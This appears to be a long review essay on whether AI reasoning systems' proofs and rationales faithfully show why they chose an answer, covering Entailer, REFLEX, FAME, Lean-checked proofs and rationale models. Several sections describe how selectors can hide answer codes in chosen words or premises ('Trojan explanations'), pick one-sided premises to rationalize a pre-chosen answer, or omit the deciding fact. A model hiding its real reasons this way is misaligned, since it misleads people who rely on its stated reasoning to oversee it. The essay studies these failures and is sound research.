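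The comparison also covers only whether the simulated run matches the code, not whether the answer follows from the run. The two seem only loosely connected. When Prolog executed the programs, they gave the right answer 47% of the time on average, while FLARE's own accuracy averaged about 70% across models and test sets. The model's answers must often have differed from what its code would have returned. The code therefore often doesn't explain the answer, although the difference makes FLARE more useful.

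### Hiding the problem and banning the answer

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It defines an explanation as a list of operations that must not reveal the final answer or any intermediate values. A separate executor receives the list but not the problem, and the explanation counts as trustworthy if the executor reaches the correct answer. For the vehicle puzzle, an explanation would have to describe how to order the vehicles without giving the order, so `print("B")` would break the rules.

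Yang measured how often the executor could recover the answers that the original model had got right. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the executor recovered 98% of these answers on grade-school math but only 39% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The recovery rate also depended heavily on how Yang prompted the model. On a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, ordinary chain of thought and a method that has the model plan first had similar accuracy (72% and 70%), but the executor recovered 96% of the right answers with chain of thought and 46% with the planning method.

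This is a good test of whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer, but not of whether they caused it, because the original model produced its own answer separately. A model could recall the answer, write steps that lead to it, and pass. The test also requires the correct answer, so an accurate record of mistaken reasoning would fail. Yang lists as a limitation that the executor is partly a language model. It could sometimes guess what the problem was and fill in a missing step, whereas a conventional solver would stop with an error.

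## The case for the guarantee: choosing the answer by searching for proofs

Selection-inference and translation to a solver both allow the answer to be chosen in advance. Proof search starts from the candidate answers, but it tries to prove all of them and returns the one with the best proof. EntailmentWriter, by contrast, received only one answer, so its proof could not affect which answer was chosen.

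The designers can now argue that comparing the proofs determines which conclusion the system returns, even if each proof aims at a conclusion fixed in advance. Similarly, a verdict can depend on how the two sides' arguments compare, even though each lawyer knows from the start which side to argue for.

### How Entailer scores a proof

Entailer, which Tafjord and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI in 2022, first turns each answer option into a statement. For the question "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow", the statements are "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". If a question has no options, another model supplies candidate answers.

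A single language model with 11 billion parameters then does three jobs:

- Given a statement, it writes premises that might entail it.
- Given a statement, it outputs a score from 0 to 1 for whether the statement is true. This is the direct score.
- Given some premises and a statement, it outputs a score from 0 to 1 for whether the premises entail the statement.

Tafjord and colleagues say that the model "believes" a statement only in the sense that it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

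In the most accurate setup, the program samples six sets of premises for each option. It discards any set in which a premise or the entailment scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest product of scores. Then it tries to prove each premise in the same way, to a depth of at most three steps. The score of a proof is:

`proof score = s(premise 1) × s(premise 2) × ... × entailment score`

Here s is the higher of the premise's direct score and the score of its own proof. If the proof scores no higher than the premise's direct score, the program discards the proof and the premise becomes a leaf. The tree therefore ends in statements to which the model itself gives high direct scores, not in facts from an outside source.

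Suppose the airport question has two options, more runways and a larger terminal. The second option and all the numbers below are invented.

| | More runways | Larger terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score of the option | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Premise 1 | An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes (0.95) | A larger terminal holds more passengers (0.95) |
| Premise 2 | More pathways usually mean less congestion (0.90) | Holding more passengers reduces air traffic congestion (0.60) |
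| Entailment score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Proof score | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.51 |

The program next tries to prove the premises. For the first runway premise, it finds that runways are pathways for airplanes (0.99) and that airports have runways (0.99), with an entailment score of 0.99. The product, 0.97, is higher than the premise's direct score of 0.95, so the program keeps this step. The score for "more runways" rises to 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.83. If nothing improves the terminal's proof, Entailer answers "more runways", even though the model gave the terminal the higher direct score.

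### Can an option win on belief alone?

Entailer scores each answer option only by its proof, which must have at least one step, so an option can't win on direct belief alone. Tafjord and colleagues give this rule in the full algorithm, which is in an appendix. The main description is a little confusing because it gives every statement in the tree the higher of its direct score and its proof score. If that applied to the options too, the terminal would win with its direct score of 0.85, and its weak proof wouldn't affect the result.

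Tafjord and colleagues also tested a version that returns whichever answer has the highest confidence, whether that confidence comes from a direct score or a proof. In the airport example, this version would choose the terminal. They acknowledge that it loses the guarantee of faithfulness. It chose an answer other than the one with the best proof for 16.8% of questions in one science set and 14.2% in a set about how one quantity affects another. It was also not significantly more accurate.

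The proofs seem to change the answers, even though choosing by proof and choosing by direct score were each right on 75.2% of the 500 science questions. On 51 questions, the direct score chose the right answer and the proofs led to a wrong one. Since the totals are equal, the opposite must have happened on about 51 others, so the two methods disagreed on at least a fifth of the questions.

The proofs help most when the model is unsure of an option but sure of the premises. Entailer's model, for example, was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. A proof from those premises gives the option support that the direct answer lacked.

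A premise that nearly repeats the option gets around the rule about direct belief, though, and about 20% of those 51 errors had one. Suppose the terminal's proof used the premise "Making the terminal bigger reduces air traffic congestion". This restates the option, so the model would probably score it at about 0.85, with an entailment score close to 1. The terminal would then beat the runways, 0.85 to 0.83, essentially on direct belief. A reader could at least see that such a proof only restates the option.

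It is harder to see from the winning tree why it won. Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs faithful because the selected answer always has the highest-scoring proof. That is true, but it depends on how the scores of all the proofs compare. If the model had found a higher-scoring proof for the terminal, the answer would have changed even though the runway proof stayed the same. A complete explanation would have to include the losing proofs and the scores.

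### REFLEX and the whole system

Entailer scores each option separately, so the model may accept statements that contradict each other. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this with a system called REFLEX. REFLEX uses Entailer's model to work backward from all the options at once and joins the results into one graph of beliefs. It also adds the negation of each statement.

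Every statement in the graph starts with the model's label, true or false, and a confidence. The rules say that certain premises entail a conclusion, that a statement and its negation should have opposite labels, and that at least one option must be true, preferably only one. Changing a label costs the confidence in that label, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in that rule. A conventional solver then finds the set of labels that minimizes

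`total cost = cost of changed labels + cost of broken rules`

One question was what happens if you heat ice. The model labeled it true that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements entail that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet it labeled that conclusion false. The lowest-penalty way to remove the contradiction was to change this one label to true, which gave the right answer.

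Kassner and colleagues took the rules whose premises the system labeled true and measured consistency as the share whose conclusions it also labeled true. REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96% on three sets of questions, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

They call the repaired graph faithful because it represents the reasoning behind "the overall system's" prediction, and they say explicitly that they make no claims about the language model's internal reasoning. This is a more careful claim than most in this field. The overall system consists of the language model, the program that builds the graph, and the solver, which computes the answer from the labels, rules and confidences. The claim doesn't cover why the language model gave a statement a particular label or wrote one rule and not another.

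Faithfulness to the whole system is still useful. REFLEX once concluded that river deltas always provide fresh water, and its graph traces this conclusion to two false beliefs: that a delta is a kind of reservoir, and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. A user can find and correct these beliefs without knowing where the model got them.

But the graph is easy to misread, even as an account of the whole system. REFLEX allows an option to win on the model's direct belief alone. If the model accepts exactly one option and nothing in the graph conflicts with this, the solver leaves the labels unchanged and that option wins. The premises beneath it may be good, but the answer would have been the same without them.

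Influence can also run from the answer to the premises. In a question about which object will most likely float in water, the model had correctly rejected the glass marble, but some of its other beliefs implied that the marble would float. The solver kept the rejection and changed the weakest of the other beliefs from true to false. This is sound logic, since a false conclusion means that something in the argument for it is wrong. However, a reader would be mistaken to assume that the premises had decided the answer. Reading the whole graph would help, but it averages more than 350 statements per question.

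### FAME and looking ahead

In Entailer and REFLEX, the language model writes the premises, so it can make up a false one that supports an option. FAME, the system in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), takes its facts from a fixed collection. It also builds its trees forward, from the facts toward the option, though it builds them separately for each option, with that option as the target.

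A language model called the controller receives the option, the tree so far and up to 25 candidate premises. It proposes retrieving more facts, combining some premises, or stopping and labelling the option "proved" or "unproved". A separate model writes each new conclusion from the chosen premises, much as in selection-inference.

A step that looks good now may lead nowhere, so FAME uses Monte Carlo planning to try out sequences of steps before it chooses a tree. In each of 30 trials, it follows the most promising steps so far, adds a new one, scores the resulting tree, and uses this score to update its estimates for the earlier steps. It also gives some preference to steps it has rarely tried. FAME answered 67.7% of development questions correctly with this method, compared with 64.2% with beam search and 59.1% when it always took the controller's first choice.

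The final score for an option is:

`option score = (tree score + controller's probability of "proved") / 2`

The tree score measures whether the steps are valid and whether the last conclusion supports the option. The controller's half of the formula is a problem for the guarantee because it can make the option with the worse tree win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the runway tree scores 0.80 and the terminal tree 0.70, while the controller gives "proved" a probability of 0.50 for the runways and 0.90 for the terminal. The runways average 0.65 and the terminal averages 0.80, so the terminal wins.

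The training makes this more of a worry. Hong and colleagues had the controller build trees for wrong options, then retrained it to output "unproved" at every stage of those trees. The controller could learn to recognize a wrong option by its wording, before it has a tree to judge. Creswell and Shanahan avoided this kind of incentive by not training their system for accuracy on final answers.

The fixed collection of facts helped. Hong and colleagues had three students check explanations for 50 questions. All of FAME's facts were true, compared with 73% of those from a small version of Entailer. In 46% of FAME's trees, the facts were true, the steps were valid and the conclusion supported the chosen answer, compared with 24% of Entailer's. The figure for ChatGPT was 14%, although it answered 92% of the questions correctly. However, Hong and colleagues call a tree faithful if its conclusion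 supports the chosen option, which doesn't establish that the system chose the option because of the tree.

### When the model already favors an option

Suppose the model favors the larger terminal before it writes anything, perhaps only because of where this option appears in the list. It then writes careful premises for the terminal and sloppy ones for the runways, so the terminal's proof scores higher. The answer still depends on the proofs, because replacing the good proof with a bad one would change it. But the proofs differ in quality because of the earlier preference, which appears in neither tree. Under the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues, the explanation is missing a critical cause.

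A model's preference for an answer is harmless if the tree shows the reason for it. For example, the model may favor "more runways" because it has learned that runways are pathways for airplanes, and the tree may include that fact as a premise. Preferences are a problem when their causes don't appear in any premise.

Models slant their reasoning toward answers they already favor. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly three small models favored each option when answering directly, then had them write a chain of thought. In the closest analysis, which covered one model on commonsense questions, when the model strongly favored an option, its reasoning was more likely to support that option and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Proof search removes part of this bias by requiring a case for every option, but it can't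 ensure that the model makes each case equally well.

However, the slant may not come from bad writing. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models argue both sides of 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. Another language model judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when defending the side they had favored beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those for the side the model had not favored as clearer and more relevant.

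One explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions. When both sides argued simultaneously, it picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time across different debaters, and Carro and colleagues also suspect that its prior beliefs mattered. If so, Entailer could have the same problem, because the same model writes and scores the premises. Even if it wrote equally good proofs for every option, it could still give higher scores to the premises that fit its preference.

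Checking whether each proof is valid doesn't solve the problem. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), three models that are now old explained each of two possible causes or effects of an event. GPT-3.5 translated each explanation into Prolog, and a solver tried to build a proof from it. Choosing the option by whether a proof existed was right only 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could usually write a consistent explanation for the wrong option too.

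Dalal and colleagues did better, 70% to 77%, when they also counted how simple the explanation was, how well each step held up, and how much it hedged. Hedging was a useful clue because the models used more words like "might" and "could" when they explained the weaker option. But the models may hedge because they already doubt that option. A system that picks the more confident explanation would then be relying partly on the models' earlier preference.

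REFLEX's solver has the same problem, because it can weigh only what the language model has written. One question was which of these a human can't survive losing: the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX answered "a lung" because the graph had no rule that a person can live with one lung. Kassner and colleagues found missing rules in about 30% of the 50 wrong answers they examined. These cases don't show that the model left out rules because it favored an answer, but a model that did so could produce the same result.

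### Replacing the scores with a strict check

A stricter test would leave less room for bias toward one answer. In mathematics, a system can translate each candidate answer into a formal statement and try to prove it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. If the translation is correct, only the right answer can be proved. A model biased toward a wrong answer may make more attempts to prove it, but they will all fail.

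*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying to prove several candidate answers can also expose a bad translation. In one problem, children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the goal is to find the number of children. A formalizer left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. Since the problem has just one answer, the translation must be wrong. The test caught errors in 1.8% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the translations, and in at least 6.1% of the statements from weaker formalizers. It misses any error that doesn't lead to two proved answers, so the true rates are probably higher.

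The check also can't select an answer when no proof passes, so Lin and colleagues fall back on a vote among the candidate answers. With their weakest source of candidates and the smaller of their two provers (the models that write the proofs), the system proved the right answer to 40.5% of problems and got 59.8% right overall. About a third of its right answers therefore had no proof.

To save computation, Lin and colleagues also stopped proving each candidate separately. Their prover receives all the candidates at once, reasons freely, lists the ones it predicts it can prove, and only then writes a proof. This matches the accuracy of the older method with about a sixth of the output. But the prover now picks an answer before it writes the proof, and the method doesn't compare that proof with any others. Lean's acceptance of the proof is a strong reason to believe the formal statement, but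 it doesn't explain why the prover picked that answer.

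## The case against: whatever chooses the premises may already have chosen the answer

Lin and colleagues' prover picks an answer and then proves it. Critics argue that the same thing can happen unseen in systems that seem to reason first, because whatever chooses the premises may settle on an answer before choosing them. This argument predates selection-inference and comes from research on programs that pick a few words from a text and classify the text using only those words.

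### Picking words, then classifying

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a text classifier into two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. In one example, a review gives a beer five stars for its looks, and the selector should pick the words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

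Lei and colleagues trained the selector and the predictor together, without examples of which words to select. Training penalized wrong labels, each selected word, and selections that jumped around the text instead of forming phrases. The results looked sensible. For ratings of appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance.

The design has a guarantee much like selection-inference's. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls it "certification of exclusion", meaning that a word the selector leaves out can't contribute to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, which never receives the word. But the selector processes the whole text, so a word it leaves out can still affect which other words it selects.

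*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the selection step can hide. An ordinary classifier first reads a whole movie review and judges it positive or negative. The selector then passes the predictor the first word of the review if the verdict is positive, or the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. For a negative review that begins "The plot drags", the predictor would receive "The plot" and answer "negative". Its answer depends entirely on the selected words, but they don't explain why the classifier judged the review negative.

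That version is easy to detect, since nobody would take "The plot" for a reason. In a subtler version, the hidden classifier decides as before, and the selector then picks the review's three most positive or three most negative words to match the verdict. "Dull", "lifeless" and "mess" would look like a good explanation for a negative verdict, even if the hidden classifier had based it on the director's name. Zheng and colleagues add that a single neural network could learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, so there need not be a separate component to find.

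### Why one feature can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the two parts together can favor this trick.

Their lemma concerns an input with D features, such as words or pixels, that belongs to one of K classes. The selector picks some features, and the predictor receives the input with the others blanked out. Training maximizes the predictor's accuracy minus a penalty that rises with the number of selected features. According to the lemma, if the input fully determines the class and K is no larger than D, the best solution selects at most one feature.

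The proof works by constructing a code. The selector works out the class from the full input. If it is class 7, the selector picks feature number 7. The predictor ignores what the feature contains and looks only at which position isn't blank. There are D ways to select one feature and one way to select none, so the code can distinguish all the classes as long as

`D + 1 ≥ K`

which is always true when K is no larger than D. The predictions are then perfect, and any solution that selects more features pays more for the same accuracy.

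The lemma allows the selected feature to be relevant, since one feature might sometimes be enough evidence to determine the class. But when an honest explanation needs several features, a code that needs only one scores better on the training objective. The lemma describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues also extend the idea to inputs that leave the class uncertain, where different selections stand for different probabilities.

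Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, which trains the selector and predictor together, on identifying handwritten digits from a single pixel out of 784. It got 96.0% right. They then gave the same selections to an evaluator they had trained separately on random sets of pixels. It got 11.4% right, about as good as guessing among ten digits. The pixel's value carried almost no information about the digit, so the first predictor must have relied on which pixel the selector had chosen.

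L2X selected small patches of each chest X-ray, and its predictor used them to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones with 75% accuracy. The separate evaluator was 54% accurate on the same patches, and guessing would be right about half the time.

Jethani and colleagues fix this by training the predictor on random selections, so that it never learns patterns in the selector's choices. Accuracy on the digits fell slightly, to 93.8%, but the separate evaluator now got 86.7% right from the selected pixels.

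### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

The two versions of Zheng and colleagues' hidden classifier match failures that Jacovi and Goldberg had already named in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). In a Trojan explanation, the selection encodes the answer in a way that a reader wouldn't expect, such as through the number or position of the selected words, or by selecting commas for one class and periods for another.

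A dominant selector chooses the answer for one reason and passes a different one to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It has also learned, from examples that people marked up, not to give a country's name as a reason, so it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative". If the film were about Hawaii, the answer would be "positive".

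Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder, described as nice and sturdy but too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. One selector picks only the word "nice", and the predictor answers "positive". That is the correct reading of the word, but the selector had already determined the answer by picking it.

A separately trained evaluator would expose the Trojan explanation, because it hasn't learned the code, but not the dominant selector, because it would also classify "nice" as positive and "disappointed" as negative.

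Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that can cover both failures. They call an explanation "encoding" if the fact that the selector picked certain features is informative about the label, beyond what those features reveal by themselves. In symbols, this means that

`P(label | selected content, selector picked it) ≠ P(label | selected content)`

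for some selections that actually occur. "Nice" is an example, because plenty of bad reviews contain the word somewhere, so its presence is only weak evidence of a good review. But if a selector has read the whole review, and picks "nice" only after judging the review positive, its choice is much stronger evidence.

Explanations that aren't encoding have a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get." For example, an explanation that always selects the same features has this property, because the selection can't depend on anything the reader doesn't see.

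### What happens in trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether real selections contain hidden signals. They trained another classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On movie reviews, it correctly guessed the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions. Verdicts might tend to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

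Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, ran a more decisive test. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, which is generally impossible without knowing the claim. A model trained on the passages alone got only 56% right. Holvoet then trained a selector and predictor together, with a penalty whenever the selector picked a word from the claim. The selector learned to pick no words from the claim, but the predictor still got 80% right. A separately trained model got 49% right from the same words.

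The separately trained model may have done poorly partly because it had learned from full texts and scattered words were unfamiliar. But the gap between 56% and 80% is hard to explain unless the selector had itself compared the claim with the passage and signaled the result.

The penalty pushed the selector toward a code, so this result mainly shows that a code is possible. However, even without the penalty, some of Holvoet's models learned to leave out nearly all of the claim. They selected only 2% to 4% of it and still got 75% to 77% right. Others, which differed only in their random starting point, selected up to 94% of the claim.

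*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* suggests why the selector's starting point may matter so much. If the selector starts by picking an uninformative sentence, the predictor learns to work with that sentence and does badly on the better one, which it wasn't trained on. Switching to the better sentence would then lower accuracy, so training keeps the selector on its original choice.

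Accidental patterns can grow in a similar way. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a case where the selector gave a single period as the explanation for a beer review's positive rating, though they say they cherry-picked the example. If the selector happens to pick periods more often in positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as praise, and further training strengthens the association.

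Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review. It got about 95% right on the reviews it had trained on, while a predictor trained on whole reviews got about 58% right when given the same fragments. They take this as evidence that predictors learn meaningless patterns. But the first predictor didn't reach that accuracy on new reviews, so the result looks more like memorization than a working code.

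Zheng and colleagues asked whether people could understand a selector well enough to notice such problems. They took two models that rate movie reviews and replaced one word of a review at a time with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". When the rating stayed the same, the selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes in selection involved words other than the replaced one.

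They then showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten examples of a model's selections before and after a word change. For each of 20 new sentences, the students tried to tell the model's real pair of selections from a mismatched pair. The students got 45 out of 80 right, and guessing would get about 40.

None of this shows that the selectors were using a code. A review often contains several words that would support the same rating equally well, and it may not matter much which one the selector picks. But the study does cast doubt on whether people could rule out a hidden decision by watching what the selector does. Zheng and colleagues argue that accepting a selection without knowing why the selector made it is no different from accepting a black box's prediction without any explanation.

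### From words to premises

In a proof system, the selector picks sentences instead of words. If it picks 2 of the 10 sentences in the context, there are 45 possible pairs, so the choice can carry log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits of information. Naming one of four answers takes 2 bits, so a single selection could contain a hidden code for the answer.

But the inference model must also be able to decode the signal. The input to Jethani and colleagues' predictor showed which positions were blank. The inference model in selection-inference receives the chosen sentences without the other eight, so its input doesn't show which of the 45 possible pairs was chosen. The signal would have to come from the sentences themselves, for example from their order. Three sentences can go in six orders, which is enough to encode four answers.

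Even then, the inference model wouldn't have the four answers, because it isn't given the question. It would have to write a conclusion that the halter then matched to the intended option. This seems far-fetched unless someone trained all the components together. A reader could also catch many codes of this kind by checking the steps, since a conclusion that depends on the order of the sentences often won't follow from their meaning.

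One-sided selection is a much simpler way for the selector to decide the answer. It needs no code, and every step can be valid. Suppose the question is whether a third runway would lead to fewer or more delays at a busy airport, and the context contains these six statements, all of them true:

| Premises for "fewer delays" | Premises for "more delays" |
|---|---|
| 1. A third runway would let more planes take off and land each hour. | 4. Airlines usually add flights when an airport gets a new runway. |
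| 2. When more planes can take off and land each hour, the lines for the runways usually get shorter. | 5. More flights at this airport would mean longer waits for gates. |
| 3. Most delays at this airport come from lines for the runways. | 6. Longer waits for gates cause delays. |

The inference model derives from premises 1 and 2 that a third runway would usually shorten the lines for the runways. It then adds premise 3 and derives that the third runway would probably lead to fewer delays.

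It concludes from premises 4 and 5 that a third runway would usually mean longer waits for gates. It then adds premise 6 and concludes that the runway would probably lead to more delays.

Both proofs are valid by the field's informal standard, since someone who knew only a proof's three premises would reasonably accept its conclusion. Someone who knew all six would probably say that the answer depends on which effect is larger. The selector's choice of premises determines which answer the system gives, and that choice could be based on the question's similarity to news stories about airport expansions. The inference model works correctly either way.

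One way to test for this problem would be to change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the answer options, and see whether the selector switches to premises 4, 5 and 6. This would be a better test than replacing premise 2 with its opposite, which would change the conclusion but wouldn't show why the selector had passed over those three premises.

Selection-inference made a similar choice in the rhino puzzle, when its selector picked the one green rhino over the two white ones.

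In strict deductive logic, a valid proof stays valid however many premises we add, so two valid proofs can reach contradictory conclusions only if their premises contradict each other. Even a biased selector therefore can't reach a wrong answer through valid steps on a consistent ProofWriter puzzle, though it may still have settled on the right answer before choosing its premises.

The runway proofs are different because they rely on words like "usually" and "probably", so further facts can overturn their conclusions. The same is true of many practical questions in medicine, law and policy. One-sided selection of premises is therefore most dangerous on these questions, where people would most like to see the reasoning.

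### When the deciding fact is missing

A proof can also omit a good reason for the selector's choice. Suppose the context has a seventh statement, that the airport's gates are already full, which would be a sensible reason to prefer premises 4, 5 and 6. The proof works without this statement, so the selector may never pick it. A reader who knew that new gates were about to open then couldn't tell from the proof that they mattered.

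Jethani and colleagues call such facts control flow features, because they determine which other facts matter. Their example is troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is useful for predicting the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to pick the appropriate image, then leave that result out of its selection.

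In a second lemma, they prove that training the two parts together favors this omission when each selected feature adds a penalty. The kind of image the predictor receives identifies the case, so selecting the troponin as well would add a penalty without improving the prediction. In their tests on artificial data, three jointly trained methods selected the control flow feature between 24% and 62% of the time. Their own method, which trains the predictor separately, selected it every time.

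### Would anything teach a selector to do this?

Defenders of selection-inference have a good reply to the worry about hidden codes. Creswell and Shanahan trained the selector and the inference model separately, and neither for final accuracy. The inference model therefore could not learn a code from the selector's choices, and nothing rewarded the selector for inventing one. Research on picking words supports this reply, since Holvoet and Jethani et al. both attribute the codes to joint training.

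Training the selector and predictor separately may not remove every signal. Jacovi and Goldberg also tested FRESH, which trains one after the other. Their classifier could still guess FRESH's decisions from the positions of the selected words slightly more often than chance, at 54% instead of 50% for movie reviews and 35% instead of 25% for news topics. But these figures are lower than those for Lei and colleagues' model (69% and 41%), and they may again reflect only where useful words tend to appear.

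The reply is weaker against one-sided selection, which doesn't require the two models to cooperate. The inference model only has to draw the conclusion its premises support, as it was designed to do. The selector needs an answer and the ability to recognize premises that lead to it. A model that can answer the question in one pass already has the answer, and learning to build proofs teaches it which premises lead to which conclusions.

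The training proofs may even encourage a selector to choose premises that fit an answer already chosen. EntailmentBank's annotators knew the correct answer before they chose their facts, so a selector that learns to imitate them learns to pick facts the way someone who already knew the answer would.

Puli and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem isn't confined to pairs of small networks. Using a measure based on their definition, they also found encoding in explanations that a large language model had generated for the sentiment of movie reviews. We would still need to measure how often a model does the same when choosing premises for a proof, and how often it has settled on an answer by then.

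Searching over many proofs can favor one answer even if the selector doesn't. Suppose the selector has no preference about the runway, and ten runs produce five proofs for each answer. In Creswell and Shanahan's system, which proof is returned depends on the value function, which receives the question and was trained on proofs of right answers. If it has learned to favor "fewer delays", it may give the five proofs of that answer higher scores, and the search will discard the other five.

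Rewarding right final answers would add more pressure to choose the answer first. A selector that answered first and picked premises to match would get the same reward as one that weighed all the premises. If its quick answers were usually right, answering first might earn the reward more reliably. And if the inference model trained on the same reward, the two could learn a code in which the choice of premises signals the answer, as in the research on picking words.

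A neutral selector would solve the problem, but it is hard to see how to build one. Jacovi and Goldberg say the selector would have to summarize the text without access to the task, and that they knew of no model that did this. For proofs, this would mean choosing premises without seeing the question. A selector could hardly pick out the relevant facts about an airport that way, because the question might be about delays, noise or ticket prices.

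Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose dropping the claim that the selection comes first. In their design, a model makes its decision from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same model to the same decision, and the system checks that they do. The selected words are openly presented as evidence for a decision the model has already made.

Zheng and colleagues disagree and want the selection to come before the prediction. They also object that a model may behave unpredictably when most of a text's words are masked, because such texts differ from those it learned from. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including texts with randomly masked words in the model's training data.

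## The case that a valid proof is enough, however it was found

Some people go further than Jacovi and Goldberg and think it never matters whether the decision or the evidence came first. In their view, a proof is enough if a reader can confirm its premises and see that each step follows.

On this view, a proof is a justification that anyone can examine, and its correctness depends only on the reasons it gives. A student who copies a correct proof from a classmate still hands in a correct proof. The copying matters to a teacher who wants to know what the student understands, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

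A defender of this view can accept nearly all of the critics' case. The selector may have chosen "more runways" before it picked any premises, but that would not make the airport tree a worse proof.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea, the "context of discovery", from how they defend it as correct, the "context of justification". Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, traces these terms to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, though the distinction is older.

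The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts that Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton wanted methods of inquiry that would both produce knowledge and justify it, but that 19th-century scientists increasingly judged a hypothesis by testing its consequences. Many people came to think that an idea's merit doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that every discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin we cannot trace. The idea can still be tested later by following rules, even if no rules were followed in finding it.

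Designers who promise faithfulness by construction are a little like Bacon, since they want the procedure that produces an answer to justify it too. People who think a valid proof is enough only want to check that the proof is valid.

Philosophers still disagree about how to draw the distinction, but this argument requires only a modest version of it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, reports Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that its core use is to separate descriptive questions from normative ones. Whether a proof is faithful is a descriptive question about what caused the answer, while whether it is valid is a normative question about whether the conclusion follows.

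### A theorem from November 2026

The argument is strongest in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain quantities are to compute.

One such quantity is the permanent of a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant is ad − bc. For larger tables, both quantities have one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts some of the terms. Oddly, this makes it much easier to compute. The work needed for the determinant of an n × n table grows no faster than a fixed power of n. As Lance Fortnow explains on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), Anthropic's proof establishes that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent is at least

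`2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))`

for some positive constant c, once n is large enough. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

*Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, states that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found one of the proofs, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The two companies' proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some ideas. They differ at key points but reach the same theorem. Readers can accept that theorem without knowing which idea came first in either model, or how early the model was leaning toward the conclusion.

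Mathematicians trying to prove a conjecture usually expect it to be true already. They start with the conclusion and look for premises and steps that lead to it. This is ordinary practice in mathematics, though critics would call the answer pre-committed if a proof system did the same. The practice does no harm because wanting a theorem to be true doesn't make an invalid step valid.

Lean needs every step of a proof, including the obvious ones that a proof for human readers skips, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. Lean's check uses no information about the proof's author. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says of another 2026 result, about the equations of fluid flow, that nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics because anyone can run the check. That result also came with a dispute over credit for the discovery, but settling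 it would not change which steps Lean accepts.

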